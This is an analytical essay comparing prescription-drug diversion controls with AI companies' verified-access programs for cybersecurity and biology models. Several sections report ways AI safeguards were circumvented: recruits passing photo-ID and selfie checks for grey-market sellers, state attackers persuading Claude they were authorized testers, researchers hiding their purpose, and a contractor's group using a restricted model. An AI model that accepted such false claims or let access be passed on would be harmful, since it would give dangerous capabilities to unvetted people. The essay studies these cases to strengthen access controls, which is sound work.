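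In 2007 Congress barred the use of federal funds for prescriptions written on ordinary paper under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. From October 2008 the prescription forms needed features to prevent copying, alteration and counterfeiting. The rule exempted prescriptions sent by telephone, fax or computer. It also did little about stolen pads, since a sheet from a stolen tamper-resistant pad is at least as convincing as one from an ordinary pad. Some states print serial numbers on the forms, but these help only once the doctor notices the theft.

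Electronic prescribing was a bigger change. The DEA began allowing it for controlled substances in 2010, under part 1311 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An approved outside body must first check the doctor's identity, although a hospital can do this for its own staff. The doctor then signs with any two of a password, a biometric such as a fingerprint, and a separate physical device, and must use both again for each new patient. Two people must take part in giving a doctor permission to sign for controlled drugs in the prescribing software. The doctor may not share the device and must report its loss within one business day of discovering it.

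Many doctors were slow to adopt electronic prescribing until the law required it. New York made it compulsory for most prescriptions in 2016, and in 2018 Congress passed a law requiring it for controlled drugs covered by Medicare's drug benefit.

An electronic prescription goes from the doctor's software to the pharmacy, so the patient never has a document to alter. Electronic prescribing is a strong remedy for forged paper prescriptions, though it probably had little effect on the total supply of drugs. Everson and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Electronic Prescribing of Controlled Substances With Opioid Prescribing Rates*, compared US states over time and did not find that opioid prescribing fell as electronic prescribing spread. But total prescribing is a poor measure of forgery, because if forgeries were a small share of prescriptions, all of them could disappear without visibly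 changing a state's total.

Some fraud has since occurred in the electronic system. Federal prosecutors have charged people with taking over doctors' prescribing accounts, or opening accounts in doctors' names without their knowledge, and ordering oxycodone and other drugs. An impostor who passes the identity check at enrollment receives a working signing device. Every order the impostor sends then passes two-factor authentication, which protects a credential from use by others but doesn't check whether it was issued to the right person.

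Paper forgery and account fraud are not counted well enough to show how much of one turned into the other. But a single success can clearly do more damage now, because a stolen account can send orders to pharmacies in several states on the same day, while a stolen pad runs out and somebody has to carry each sheet to a counter. However, electronic orders leave better evidence, since each has a time, an account and a destination. In many states, doctors can also use the monitoring program to check for prescriptions filled in their names that they never wrote.

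### Verified access for cybersecurity

AI companies' verification programs mostly remove restrictions from models that already have the dangerous capability. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted-access Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, so scientists using the public model lose almost no performance on that kind of work.

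OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how responses differ by level of access. A user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw. Defenders use such demonstrations to check that a repair works. The model refuses under ordinary access but writes the demonstration under trusted access. If the user then asks to run the attack against a live internet address, the trusted-access model declines, but a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complies. OpenAI trained the specialized model mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable.

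OpenAI now calls its cybersecurity tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, companies, governments | Identity, security experience and intended work | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work, such as malware analysis |
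| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Similar information, with approval for a higher-risk tier | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialized cyber models |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; registration details for organizations; a description of the work | Defensive work, including malware analysis and checking whether a vulnerability is real |
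| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | All of the above, plus evidence of a security testing record | Authorized simulated attacks and development of attack tools, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users |

A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval at OpenAI, and approval doesn't cover every model. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue users, and even Red customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The reduced refusals are off by default, so an administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects.

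Anthropic publishes more detail about the evidence it wants. An established testing firm applying for Red Team Access can, for example, show an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certifications, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's own testing team must show that the company runs a security program, name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and give some evidence of the team's skill.

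Anthropic prefers links to registries and certification directories that it can check for itself, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. As with electronic prescribing, the advantage is that the applicant no longer carries the document from the issuer to the gatekeeper. The name in the registry must also match the applicant's, or a fraudster could point to someone else's certificate.

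The tiers differ a lot in how much time they allow for investigation. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions are taking longer because of high demand. Two days may be enough to confirm an applicant's identity and read a description of their work, but not to find out whether the description is true.

Some judgments about purpose concern the whole organization. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, as of October 2026, lists reasons an applicant might be refused, including the risk that capabilities could be diverted and the risk that someone could compel the organization to give them access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A genuine company can therefore be refused because of where it operates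 or whom it works for.

### Keeping an account with its owner

A verified account is worth stealing, so both companies require extra security. Since June 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on its Advanced Account Security. Organizations can instead attest that their staff sign in with phishing-resistant authentication, which works only on the genuine website. An ordinary one-time code is less secure because a user can be tricked into typing it into a fake site. Customers using GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must also connect from approved network addresses.

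Anthropic currently accepts any multi-factor authentication for Defense Access, but will require phishing-resistant authentication from December 15, 2026. On the same date it will stop allowing long-lived API keys, the passwords that let software use a model without a person signing in. Until then, customers must replace these keys at least every seven days. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes an alternative that gives software temporary credentials with limited permissions, so a thief who copies one has less time to use it.

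Anthropic's higher tiers also require company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks. Specialized Access adds a single company sign-in and malware protection on managed devices. An organization applying for any tier attests that it has the required controls. For electronic prescriptions, the DEA goes further and requires an outside audit or certification of the prescribing software.

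A doctor personally signs each electronic prescription for a controlled drug, whereas Anthropic usually verifies an organization and the person who applies on its behalf, then lets the organization assign access. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organization, and most of them may never have shown Anthropic any identification. For Red Team and Specialized Access, an organization can add only members of the team named in its application.

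### Verified access for biology

Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place for users approved for cybersecurity work, whatever their tier. Life scientists have to apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which vetted organizations can use to get advanced capabilities, including Mythos 5.2.

One of OpenAI's several access routes, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is open to organizations that want to use its main models. Applicants must establish their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organization, and give a research purpose that fits its mission. OpenAI approves particular uses, such as vaccine development or public-health work, and can request more documents during the access period. The organization must also have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access.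 It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponization and monitors for abuse. Organizations that want its most capable biology models must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

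These programs rely more on the institution than the cyber routes for individuals do. That makes sense, because a university or drug company can supervise a scientist in ways an AI company can't. But this reliance could exclude competent researchers who work independently or whose institutions lack the necessary paperwork.

### Matching credentials to subjects

The existing programs mostly approve a customer for a broad kind of work. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes a finer system that would match the credential to the subject of each answer. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher has an obvious reason to ask, but the answer might also help someone make a virus evade the immune system.

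Under the proposal, a company would work with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, then decide what credential, if any, each category requires. Basic biology would require none. Gene-editing protocols might require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. As the model wrote an answer, the company would identify the answer's category and check whether the user had the matching credential. If not, the system would refuse and name the missing credential. In borderline cases, the system could instead generate the answer with extra logging and review it before the user saw it.

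This would make it harder to split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. Wybitul's system would require a credential for every answer in a restricted category, however harmless the question looked, so rewording a question would no longer be enough to get an answer.

Recognizing the category is the main technical difficulty. A company could train a separate model for each level of access but might need dozens. Classifiers are more practical, although Wybitul warns that a classifier weaker than the model it checks can miss disguised content. Wybitul also suggests storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own small module inside the model. The company could see when a module switched on, and an attacker who kept it off would lose the knowledge stored there. Nobody had tested this combination of methods when the paper appeared.

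To estimate the inconvenience of verification, Wybitul searched the topics of one million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for words related to pathogens. Matching conversations made up 0.85% of the total, compared with 2.98% for all biology. Even a crude system that required verification for every pathogen question would therefore affect fewer than one conversation in a hundred. The search terms were broad, including "neuro" and words starting with "cell", so many of the matches probably had nothing to do with pathogens.

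But the average doesn't show how unevenly the burden could fall. If 1% of users made all of these requests and used Claude as often as everyone else, 85% of their requests would need verification. Most could verify once and continue, but a biologist in a country without a recognized certificate might lose access to most of what they needed. Wybitul suggests manual approval for such people. The conversations came only from Claude's free and Pro plans, so they left out companies and laboratories that use Claude in other ways.

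Of the three checks, the proposal handles documents best, provided that the company confirms a certificate with its issuer. Identity services can check a person for under $2, but Wybitul expects these checks mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. The proposal is weakest at checking purpose. A certificate for handling dangerous pathogens is evidence of training and of an institution's trust, which may make a bad purpose less likely. But it can't show why the holder is asking a particular question, and a government weapons program could employ people who hold such certificates.

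The proposal would be a real improvement if many dangerous users are amateurs who cannot get the certificate. It would do much less against trained specialists or anyone who can borrow a specialist's account, so "solve" in the title is too strong.

### People who pass identity checks for others

Some people have already found a way around identity checks on ordinary AI accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes an investigation by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian found that after Anthropic started asking some users for photo ID and a live selfie, sellers of unauthorized access recruited people in lower-income countries to complete the checks in person. A similar market had already existed for accounts at Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to confirm that each is a different person. Scans from people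 in Cambodia and Kenya had sold for under $30.

Better detection of fake documents wouldn't stop a buyer from using an account that a recruit has verified, because the document is genuine and the recruit's face matches it. The recruit closely resembles a sham patient but may be needed only once, whereas a patient usually has to return for another prescription. Requiring new selfies at unpredictable times would force the buyer to keep the recruit available, but it would also annoy honest users and collect more of their biometric data.

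Qian's research suggests that each new control created a market for evading it and did not reduce unauthorized access overall. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because we don't know how much unauthorized access there would have been without the controls. The report concerns ordinary Claude accounts and doesn't show that anyone got into the Cyber Verification Program this way. Defense Access for individuals seems the most exposed tier, because it relies on the same kind of photo ID and selfie, plus a description of the applicant's work.

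A fake security firm would be harder to create. Someone could register a company and wait a year, but would still need two certified testers and some evidence of recent work. Those requirements should deter petty criminals. A foreign intelligence service could probably meet them, or steal the account of a firm that does.

### False claims of legitimate work

Before companies introduced strict verification, an attacker could sometimes succeed by telling a convincing lie. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses.

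Verified access would make such a lie harder to carry out. A user can't get Red Team Access just by saying in a conversation that they work for a security firm, because the firm has to apply and supply evidence that Anthropic can check. The attackers would have had to build a convincing firm or compromise a real one. A state could do either, but both take time and increase the chance of detection.

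False claims are a problem in biology too. Developing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it is meant to stop, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. The article also reports Anthropic's view that bad actors exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous requests as ordinary research.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes several biological cases among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the proposed work would have modified the virus to study traits such as how well it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic also found requests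 made through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

Anthropic couldn't determine whether the researchers meant any harm. It banned their accounts because they were doing sensitive research and trying to conceal it. In one case, a researcher used an automatically generated account and connected through computers in the United States from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes the company as saying the scientists tried to "obfuscate the purpose of their research to evade our safeguards."

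Hiding a location is weak evidence of a weapons program, since people in unsupported regions have to do it to use Claude for any purpose. Concealing the purpose of the research is more suspicious, but an honest virologist who has had many false refusals may also learn to leave out the words that seem to cause them. Evading Anthropic's regional restrictions was already a reason to close an account, so Anthropic didn't have to determine the user's intent. Prosecutors of a doctor do have to prove what the doctor knew or intended.

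Some of these users may have been trained, employed scientists of the kind a biosafety certificate is supposed to identify. If so, Anthropic could have checked their certificates and faces to confirm who they were, but it still wouldn't have known whether the research was safe to help with.

### Judging purpose from conduct

A good credential can show that a person or organization exists, has certain training or responsibilities, and can be held accountable. It also makes a ban harder to evade, because a new email address is much easier to get than a new professional record. But a company can judge the purpose of each request only from what the user does with the access.

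In cybersecurity, the legitimacy of a test depends mostly on whether the system's owner has agreed to it. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and Anthropic asks testing teams to confirm that their tests are authorized. Both companies rely largely on the customer's word, but they could check some of these claims. Anthropic already asks applicants who use Claude through a cloud provider to run a command proving that they administer the account. It could ask for similar proof before allowing an attack on a live system. Website owners routinely prove control of a site by placing a code on it. This method would be less convenient for tests of a client's systems, and wouldn't help with software that a researcher studies on their own computer.

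Biology has no equivalent of a system owner whose permission settles the matter, but a company can compare a user's requests with the work described in the application. OpenAI's terms for biology research limit an organization to its approved uses. If a laboratory approved to develop diagnostic tests started asking how to make a virus spread more easily, the mismatch would deserve attention, even if a different laboratory had a good reason to ask. The comparison works only if the application is specific, because a description such as "biomedical research" would cover almost any request.

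A change of subject still doesn't prove bad intent, since research often changes direction. The company could ask the laboratory to explain the new work and confirm the explanation with someone else at the institution. The company would have less evidence of misuse if the approved project were a cover, because the harmful requests could fit the application.

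## Diversion by people with authorized access

A drug can still reach someone else even after a gatekeeper has correctly checked the document, the person and the purpose. Some patients give away or sell their properly prescribed drugs, and some health workers steal drugs they handle at work. Neither group needs a forged document or a false name. The closest counterparts in AI access are an approved user who lets someone else use the account and a contractor who uses a restricted model without permission.

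### Patients who share their drugs

The 2024 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, sponsored by the federal agency SAMHSA, estimated that 8.0 million people aged 12 or older had misused prescription pain relievers in the previous year. The last time they did so, 42.3% got the drug from a friend or relative: 31.3% as a gift, 6.9% by buying it and 4.0% by taking it without asking. Another 40.5% had a prescription from one doctor. Only 7.6% bought the drug from a dealer or other stranger, and 1.3% stole it from a doctor's office, clinic, hospital or pharmacy. About 2% had prescriptions from more than one doctor, the behavior that monitoring programs can expose.

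The people in the 40.5% did not necessarily all deceive their doctors, because SAMHSA counts as misuse any use that a doctor did not direct, including taking your own medicine more often or in larger amounts than the label allows. Most people (70.1%) gave relief of physical pain as the main reason for their last misuse, and only 9.1% wanted to feel good or get high. Many of those with one doctor had probably taken extra pills from their own bottle, so the drugs never passed to another person.

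The number of people who misused opioids fell from 9.1 million in 2021 to 7.1 million in 2025, according to SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026). These totals include heroin but leave out illegally made fentanyl.

Pills that people give away also come mostly from ordinary prescriptions. Drug Policy Facts' *Source For Pain Relievers Used Non-Medically* quotes 2010 and 2011 survey figures on people who were given their last pain reliever by a friend or relative. Of these people, 81.6% said the giver had got the drug from just one doctor, and only 1.9% said the giver had bought it from a dealer or other stranger. Some respondents were probably guessing, but the 81.6% figure is high enough that the typical giver was almost certainly a patient with one doctor and a normal prescription. A more suspicious doctor would have had little reason to refuse that patient. Prescribing fewer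 pills would have helped more, because fewer would have been left over to give away.

Gifts are a much less common source for people who misuse these drugs often, as Jones, Paulozzi and Mack found in *Sources of Prescription Opioid Pain Relievers by Frequency of Past-Year Nonmedical Use* (2014). They combined national survey data from 2008 to 2011 and grouped users by how many days in the past year they had taken pain relievers nonmedically.

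| Most recent source | 1–29 days | 30–99 days | 100–199 days | 200–365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend or relative, free | 61.9% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 26.4% |
| Prescription from one or more doctors | 17.9% | 19.5% | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| Bought from friend or relative | 7.6% | 15.6% | 18.3% | 23.2% |
| Bought from dealer or other stranger | 2.1% | 5.3% | 8.2% | 15.2% |
| Stolen from friend or relative | 5.3% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
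| Other | 5.3% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

People in the first column made up 64% of all users, so their answers largely determine the usual statistic that most misused pills are gifts. To count days of use instead of people, suppose everyone in a column used the drugs for the number of days in the middle of its range. The heaviest users, who were 7% of the total, would then account for about 35% of all days of use, and the lightest users for about 17%. Weighted by days of use, the share of free gifts falls from 54% to about 40%, and the share from dealers rises from 4% to about 9%. This calculation is rough because the survey recorded only each person's most recent source.

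Nobody can repeat the comparison with newer data, because SAMHSA removed the frequency questions when it redesigned the survey in 2015. The definition of misuse is also broader now. Jones and colleagues' data covered only use without a prescription or for the feeling the drug caused, so a patient who took an extra pill for back pain did not count. The broader definition probably explains much of the difference between their 19.7% for doctors' prescriptions and the 2024 figure.

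An AI company could misread its data in a similar way. If it counted every approved user who had shown a colleague a restricted answer, it would find mostly casual sharing with little potential for harm. Someone who wanted months of help with an attack couldn't easily rely on favors from a friend, and would be more likely to seek their own access or pay for it. The company would do better to weight each case by how much help went to the wrong person and how dangerous that help was.

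### Theft by health workers

Researchers don't know how many health workers steal drugs. *Controlled Substance Waste*, a review article, cites estimates that 10% or more of health professionals have diverted controlled substances. Cu, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals*, give a range of 1% to 8% and add that hospitals underreport incidents. It is often unclear whether these figures cover one year or a whole career. Knight, May and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, also cite a 10% figure, but it is for health workers who abuse controlled substances, some of whom presumably get their drugs outside work. That rate is about the same as in the general population.

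Confirmed cases are much rarer than estimated ones. Three of the health systems that Knight and colleagues studied had confirmed 22 cases among about 11,500 nursing staff, or 0.2%, over periods of 8 to 24 months. If the true rate over those periods was 1%, the hospitals caught about one in five of the staff who diverted drugs. But the estimates could also be too high, and there is no good way to tell from the confirmed cases alone.

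Official reports of theft and loss have the same weakness. Hospitals and pharmacies must tell the DEA when they discover a theft or a significant loss, but the reports leave out any they don't discover.

A single insider can take a large quantity of drugs before anyone notices. In 2015, Massachusetts General Hospital paid $2.3 million to settle federal allegations that arose after two of its nurses stole nearly 16,000 pills.

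Diversion can also harm patients. In 2012, investigators traced an outbreak of hepatitis C at Exeter Hospital in New Hampshire to an infected technician who was stealing fentanyl meant for patients and leaving them contaminated syringes. Thirty-two people were infected at Exeter, and more than 40 in all, because the technician had also worked at hospitals in other states. A court sentenced the technician to 39 years in prison. Hospitals in Pennsylvania and Arizona had fired the technician after earlier incidents involving fentanyl, but each time another hospital hired the technician. Like doctors who don't know that a patient is seeing other doctors, the new employers didn't know about the earlier incidents.

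### How hospitals look for theft

In many hospitals, nurses take controlled drugs from automated dispensing cabinets, which are locked machines that log each withdrawal. The basic check is to reconcile the cabinet's log with the patient's record:

missing = dispensed − given to the patient − discarded − returned

At the hospitals in Knight and colleagues' study, checking one clinician's records by hand took 4 to 20 hours, so investigators did it only after something else had raised suspicion. Users of software that combined the records reported that the check took 10 to 30 minutes.

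Reconciliation is good at finding missing paperwork and careless theft, but staff enter most of the numbers themselves, and a false entry can make the amounts balance. Knight and colleagues therefore added records that are harder for a dishonest nurse to control, such as time-clock data and wholesalers' shipment records. A withdrawal by someone who was not at work that day is worth investigating even if the amounts balance.

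Hospitals also use dual sign-off. When a patient needs only part of a dose, a second clinician is supposed to watch a colleague discard the rest. Cu and colleagues observed 55 such disposals at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco in May and June 2025. In 38.2% of them, the person holding the drug showed the witness neither the label on the syringe nor the amount in it. The witness saw both in only 41.8%. In 80% of disposals, the person being checked entered all the data.

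None of the 55 disposals led to a discrepancy in the records, so an auditor who looked only at the signatures would have concluded that the control was working perfectly. Staff also overestimated how well it worked. The median survey respondent estimated that colleagues read the label 78% of the time, but the witness saw the label in about 53% of the disposals.

The study is small, and some of its researchers have a financial interest in camera-based alternatives. But the clinicians knew researchers were watching, so their usual practice may be worse. They also had reason to hurry. About half of the witnesses were caring for a patient when a colleague called them over, and the wait for a witness averaged 32 seconds but once reached nine minutes.

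A wider survey suggests that hospitals often install a control without following up on it. *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices* (Bastow, Borrelli and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 66 people who work on diversion in US hospital pharmacies. All those who answered for a health system said it had cameras in critical areas, but only 47% said anyone monitored them. Nearly 90% of all respondents said different people ordered and received the drugs, but fewer than two-thirds said anyone audited this separation. Only 17% of health systems and 36% of single hospitals had a witness verify how cabinets were stocked. The researchers work for a company that makes such cabinets, and only 14% of the people they contacted gave usable answers. Hospitals with weak programs were probably less likely to reply.

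Staff confidence is weak evidence that safeguards work. In *Unveiling hidden connections*, a study of two Canadian emergency departments, 69.7% of 119 staff trusted their unit's safeguards, but most were unsure whether diversion was a problem there or whether it usually went undetected.

Anomaly detection, which searches large sets of records for unusual behavior, looks more promising at first. Knight and colleagues trained a model to give each movement of a drug a risk score, using features such as late disposal or an incomplete record of what a patient received. They ran it on 27.9 million past transactions by about 20,800 clinicians. It flagged all 22 nurses the hospitals already knew had stolen drugs, and its first alert for each came a median of 74 days before the hospitals detected the theft.

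These results are weaker than they sound. The researchers trained the model on transactions they had labeled by a rule of thumb, with the riskiest 2% marked "high risk." The reported 96% accuracy measures how well the model reproduced that rule, and nobody had established that those transactions were thefts. If the model also flagged 2% of the historical transactions, it would have produced about 557,000 alerts, or 27 per clinician. Almost any busy nurse would then have had an alert at some point, and an alert before the date of an investigation would prove little. The researchers noted that for 6 of the 22 nurses, the first alert came at the start of the available data. Those nurses may already have been stealing, or the model may have flagged them for ordinary work.

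The researchers, some of whom worked for the company that sells the software, acknowledge that they tested whether it caught thieves but not how often it accused innocent people. The old methods had already caught all 22 thieves, so the study doesn't show whether the software would find thieves those methods miss. Faster access to combined records may be the more dependable benefit, because it helps investigators clear innocent people as well as catch guilty ones. Investigators still need to talk to the suspect, and Knight and colleagues cite a Mayo Clinic estimate that about 75% of investigations there ended with a confession.

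### The Mythos incident

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release to the public. Mozilla, for example, used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Within weeks, Bloomberg reported that people outside the program were using the model too.

Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems. According to Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's systems or affected its own. The company didn't name the vendor, and the investigation was still open when the article appeared.

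The rest comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Jungco and Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes. A handful of people in a private online group that looks for unreleased models reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model continuously since then and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

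The group's members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is fairly strong evidence that they had access. Bloomberg also reported that they hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but that is harder to confirm from outside, and people who have admitted to unauthorized access have a reason to describe their use as harmless. The word "leaked" may be misleading, because neither article reports that anyone copied the model's weights. As long as the group depended on somebody else's computers, Anthropic or its vendor could cut off the access.

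Verifying customers wouldn't have stopped this, since the contractor reportedly had access through work for Anthropic. AI companies often hire outside firms to test their models, and each firm adds people with access whom the company may never have met. The nearest counterpart in drug control is a pharmacy employee who takes pills from the stockroom, which checking customers' prescriptions more carefully doesn't prevent.

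David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies and that a leak was "bound to happen." Suppose, for illustration, that each authorized person has a one in a thousand chance of sharing access during a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 2.5% with 25 people, 7% with 75, and over 99% with 5,000. Limits on the number of users, like those in Anthropic's higher cybersecurity tiers, therefore greatly reduce the risk from each organization. But the limits apply separately to each organization, so a hundred organizations with 75 users each would have 7,500 users in total.

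Lindner also concluded that if a random online group could get access, China must already have done so. This is possible, but he gave no evidence for it, and the group reportedly had help from someone with legitimate access.

### Rules on passing access to others

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict what approved cybersecurity customers may do with their access. OpenAI forbids them to resell it, relay other people's requests through it, or build it into a product for outsiders. An organization must use the workspace or project named in its approval. Customers who want to use these capabilities for clients must use a separate partner program.

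As of October 2026, Anthropic limited the work to the approved organization's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wanted to test a client's systems had to submit a separate application for each service it offered. If Anthropic approved the application, the firm's staff could use the model and give the client finished work, such as a report or repaired code. The client could not send requests to the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that would let a firm's customers use the model themselves, even indirectly.

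The ban on raw output is a sensible way to let outsiders benefit without giving them access. Clinics do something similar when they have patients take methadone in front of a nurse, so that patients get the treatment but have nothing to carry away and sell. The comparison is imperfect because a security report that describes a serious flaw could be useful to a thief.

The companies can enforce some of these rules with software, but for others they depend heavily on what the customer tells them.

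| Rule | What the AI company can enforce or check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Only chosen users or projects get reduced refusals | It can withhold them from every other account | That the chosen person is the one using the account |
| Connections to GPT-6 Cyber through the API come only from approved network addresses | It can block all other addresses | That only authorized people use the approved network |
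| No resale or relaying of requests | It can look for volumes and mixtures of requests that one team would be unlikely to produce | That nobody shares access on a small scale |
| Work only on the customer's own systems, unless approved | It may notice another organization's name or code in a request | That the customer owns the system, when nothing in the request suggests otherwise |
| Clients receive only finished work | Very little, since delivery happens elsewhere | That the firm keeps its commitments |

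For the last rule, Anthropic asks the firm to confirm six security commitments and to name a company officer who signs off on them. This attestation can be valuable because honest staff learn from it what the rule is, one person becomes answerable for the rule, and Anthropic has a clear reason to end the access if the firm breaks it. But the attestation is only a promise, and Cu and colleagues' witnesses show how easily people can sign for something they haven't checked.

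An AI company has one clear advantage over a hospital because it can keep the actual request and answer, while a hospital often relies on a nurse's own account of what happened to a drug. Neither can see much of what happens afterward. The dispensing cabinet records a withdrawal precisely but not where the syringe goes next, and the AI company's log ends when the answer reaches the user's screen.

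The advantage also disappears if the company doesn't keep the log. Anthropic normally requires customers in its cybersecurity program to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. But organizations that already had an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models could use the program without any retention. Only exempt organizations could use the program on Amazon's Bedrock service, which didn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic planned to let eligible customers store the data on systems they control instead. That would protect confidential work, but investigators would depend on the customer to preserve the evidence.

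### Checks after approval

Approval shows only that certain facts about a user were true on the day of the check. The user may later change jobs, share a login or take on a client whose work Anthropic or OpenAI would not have approved. A stricter application form would not prevent this, just as a more thorough medical examination would not stop a patient from giving away leftover pills. Both companies can withdraw access, but they first have to learn about the change.

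Some methods that hospitals use could help with this. A company could compare its list of active users with the customer's current staff list each month, much as Knight and colleagues compared withdrawals with time-clock records. Giving each person a separate login would also help, since a shared one makes it impossible to tell who asked for what. Working hours would be a less useful signal than in a hospital, because AI agents often run overnight for good reasons.

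Customers could also require a second person to approve the most dangerous tasks, such as running an attack against a live system. The San Francisco study suggests that this approval will be more effective if the software shows the second person the exact request and target, has them confirm the target from an independent record, and prevents the requester from completing the form for them. Customers should require approval for only a small number of tasks, because a colleague who has to approve fifty requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them, and the log will not show the difference.

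AI companies should apply the same checks to their own staff and vendors. A contractor who tests a model may need access to a version with fewer safeguards than any customer gets, at least for part of the work. The company can limit that access to the length of the job and the models being tested, and can review the contractor's logs as closely as a customer's.

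## Gatekeepers with an interest in saying yes

In most of the cases described so far, a patient, customer or colleague deceived an honest gatekeeper. But doctors, pharmacies, drug distributors and AI companies make money by approving requests, and a few doctors and firms have earned most of their income from requests they should have refused. Better identity checks or a shared database do little good if the person reading the results would prefer to ignore them.

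### A few doctors prescribe most of the opioids

Kaliner, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020*, studied patients without cancer at Clalit Health Services, which covers about half of Israel's population. In 2010, 7% of the physicians who prescribed opioids gave them to more than 50 patients, and this group prescribed 36% of the opioids, measured by strength. By 2020 the group had grown from about 600 physicians to about 1,800, or 12% of those prescribing opioids, and it prescribed 81%. Nearly half of the prescribing physicians gave opioids to only one patient all year.

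Kiang, Humphreys and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in the United States in *Opioid prescribing patterns among medical providers in the United States, 2003-17*, which used the records of a national private insurer. In 2017, the top 1% of prescribers accounted for 49% of opioid doses and 27% of opioid prescriptions. More than half of each year's top 1% had also been in it the year before. The data covered about 670,000 prescribers in an average year, so a regulator could have monitored half of the supply by watching only about 6,700 people.

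Those 6,700 people may have had good reasons to prescribe so much. Kiang and colleagues couldn't judge whether any prescription was appropriate. The top 1% prescribed an average of 748,000 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent in 2017. A doctor would reach that figure with 41 long-term patients who each took 50 milligrams a day, which would be a small practice for a pain specialist. Anesthesiologists and specialists in pain or rehabilitation made up 28% of the top 1% but only about 2% of all prescribers.

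*Opioid prescribing patterns among medical practitioners in New South Wales, Australia* also points to the kind of patient as an explanation. The top 1% of practitioners prescribed 15% of opioids, and 93% of those practitioners belonged to a group that prescribed several kinds of painkiller to older patients. Saloner, an outside researcher Rapaport interviewed about the American findings, thought a very small number of prescribers were probably reckless and some others were probably too reluctant to treat pain.

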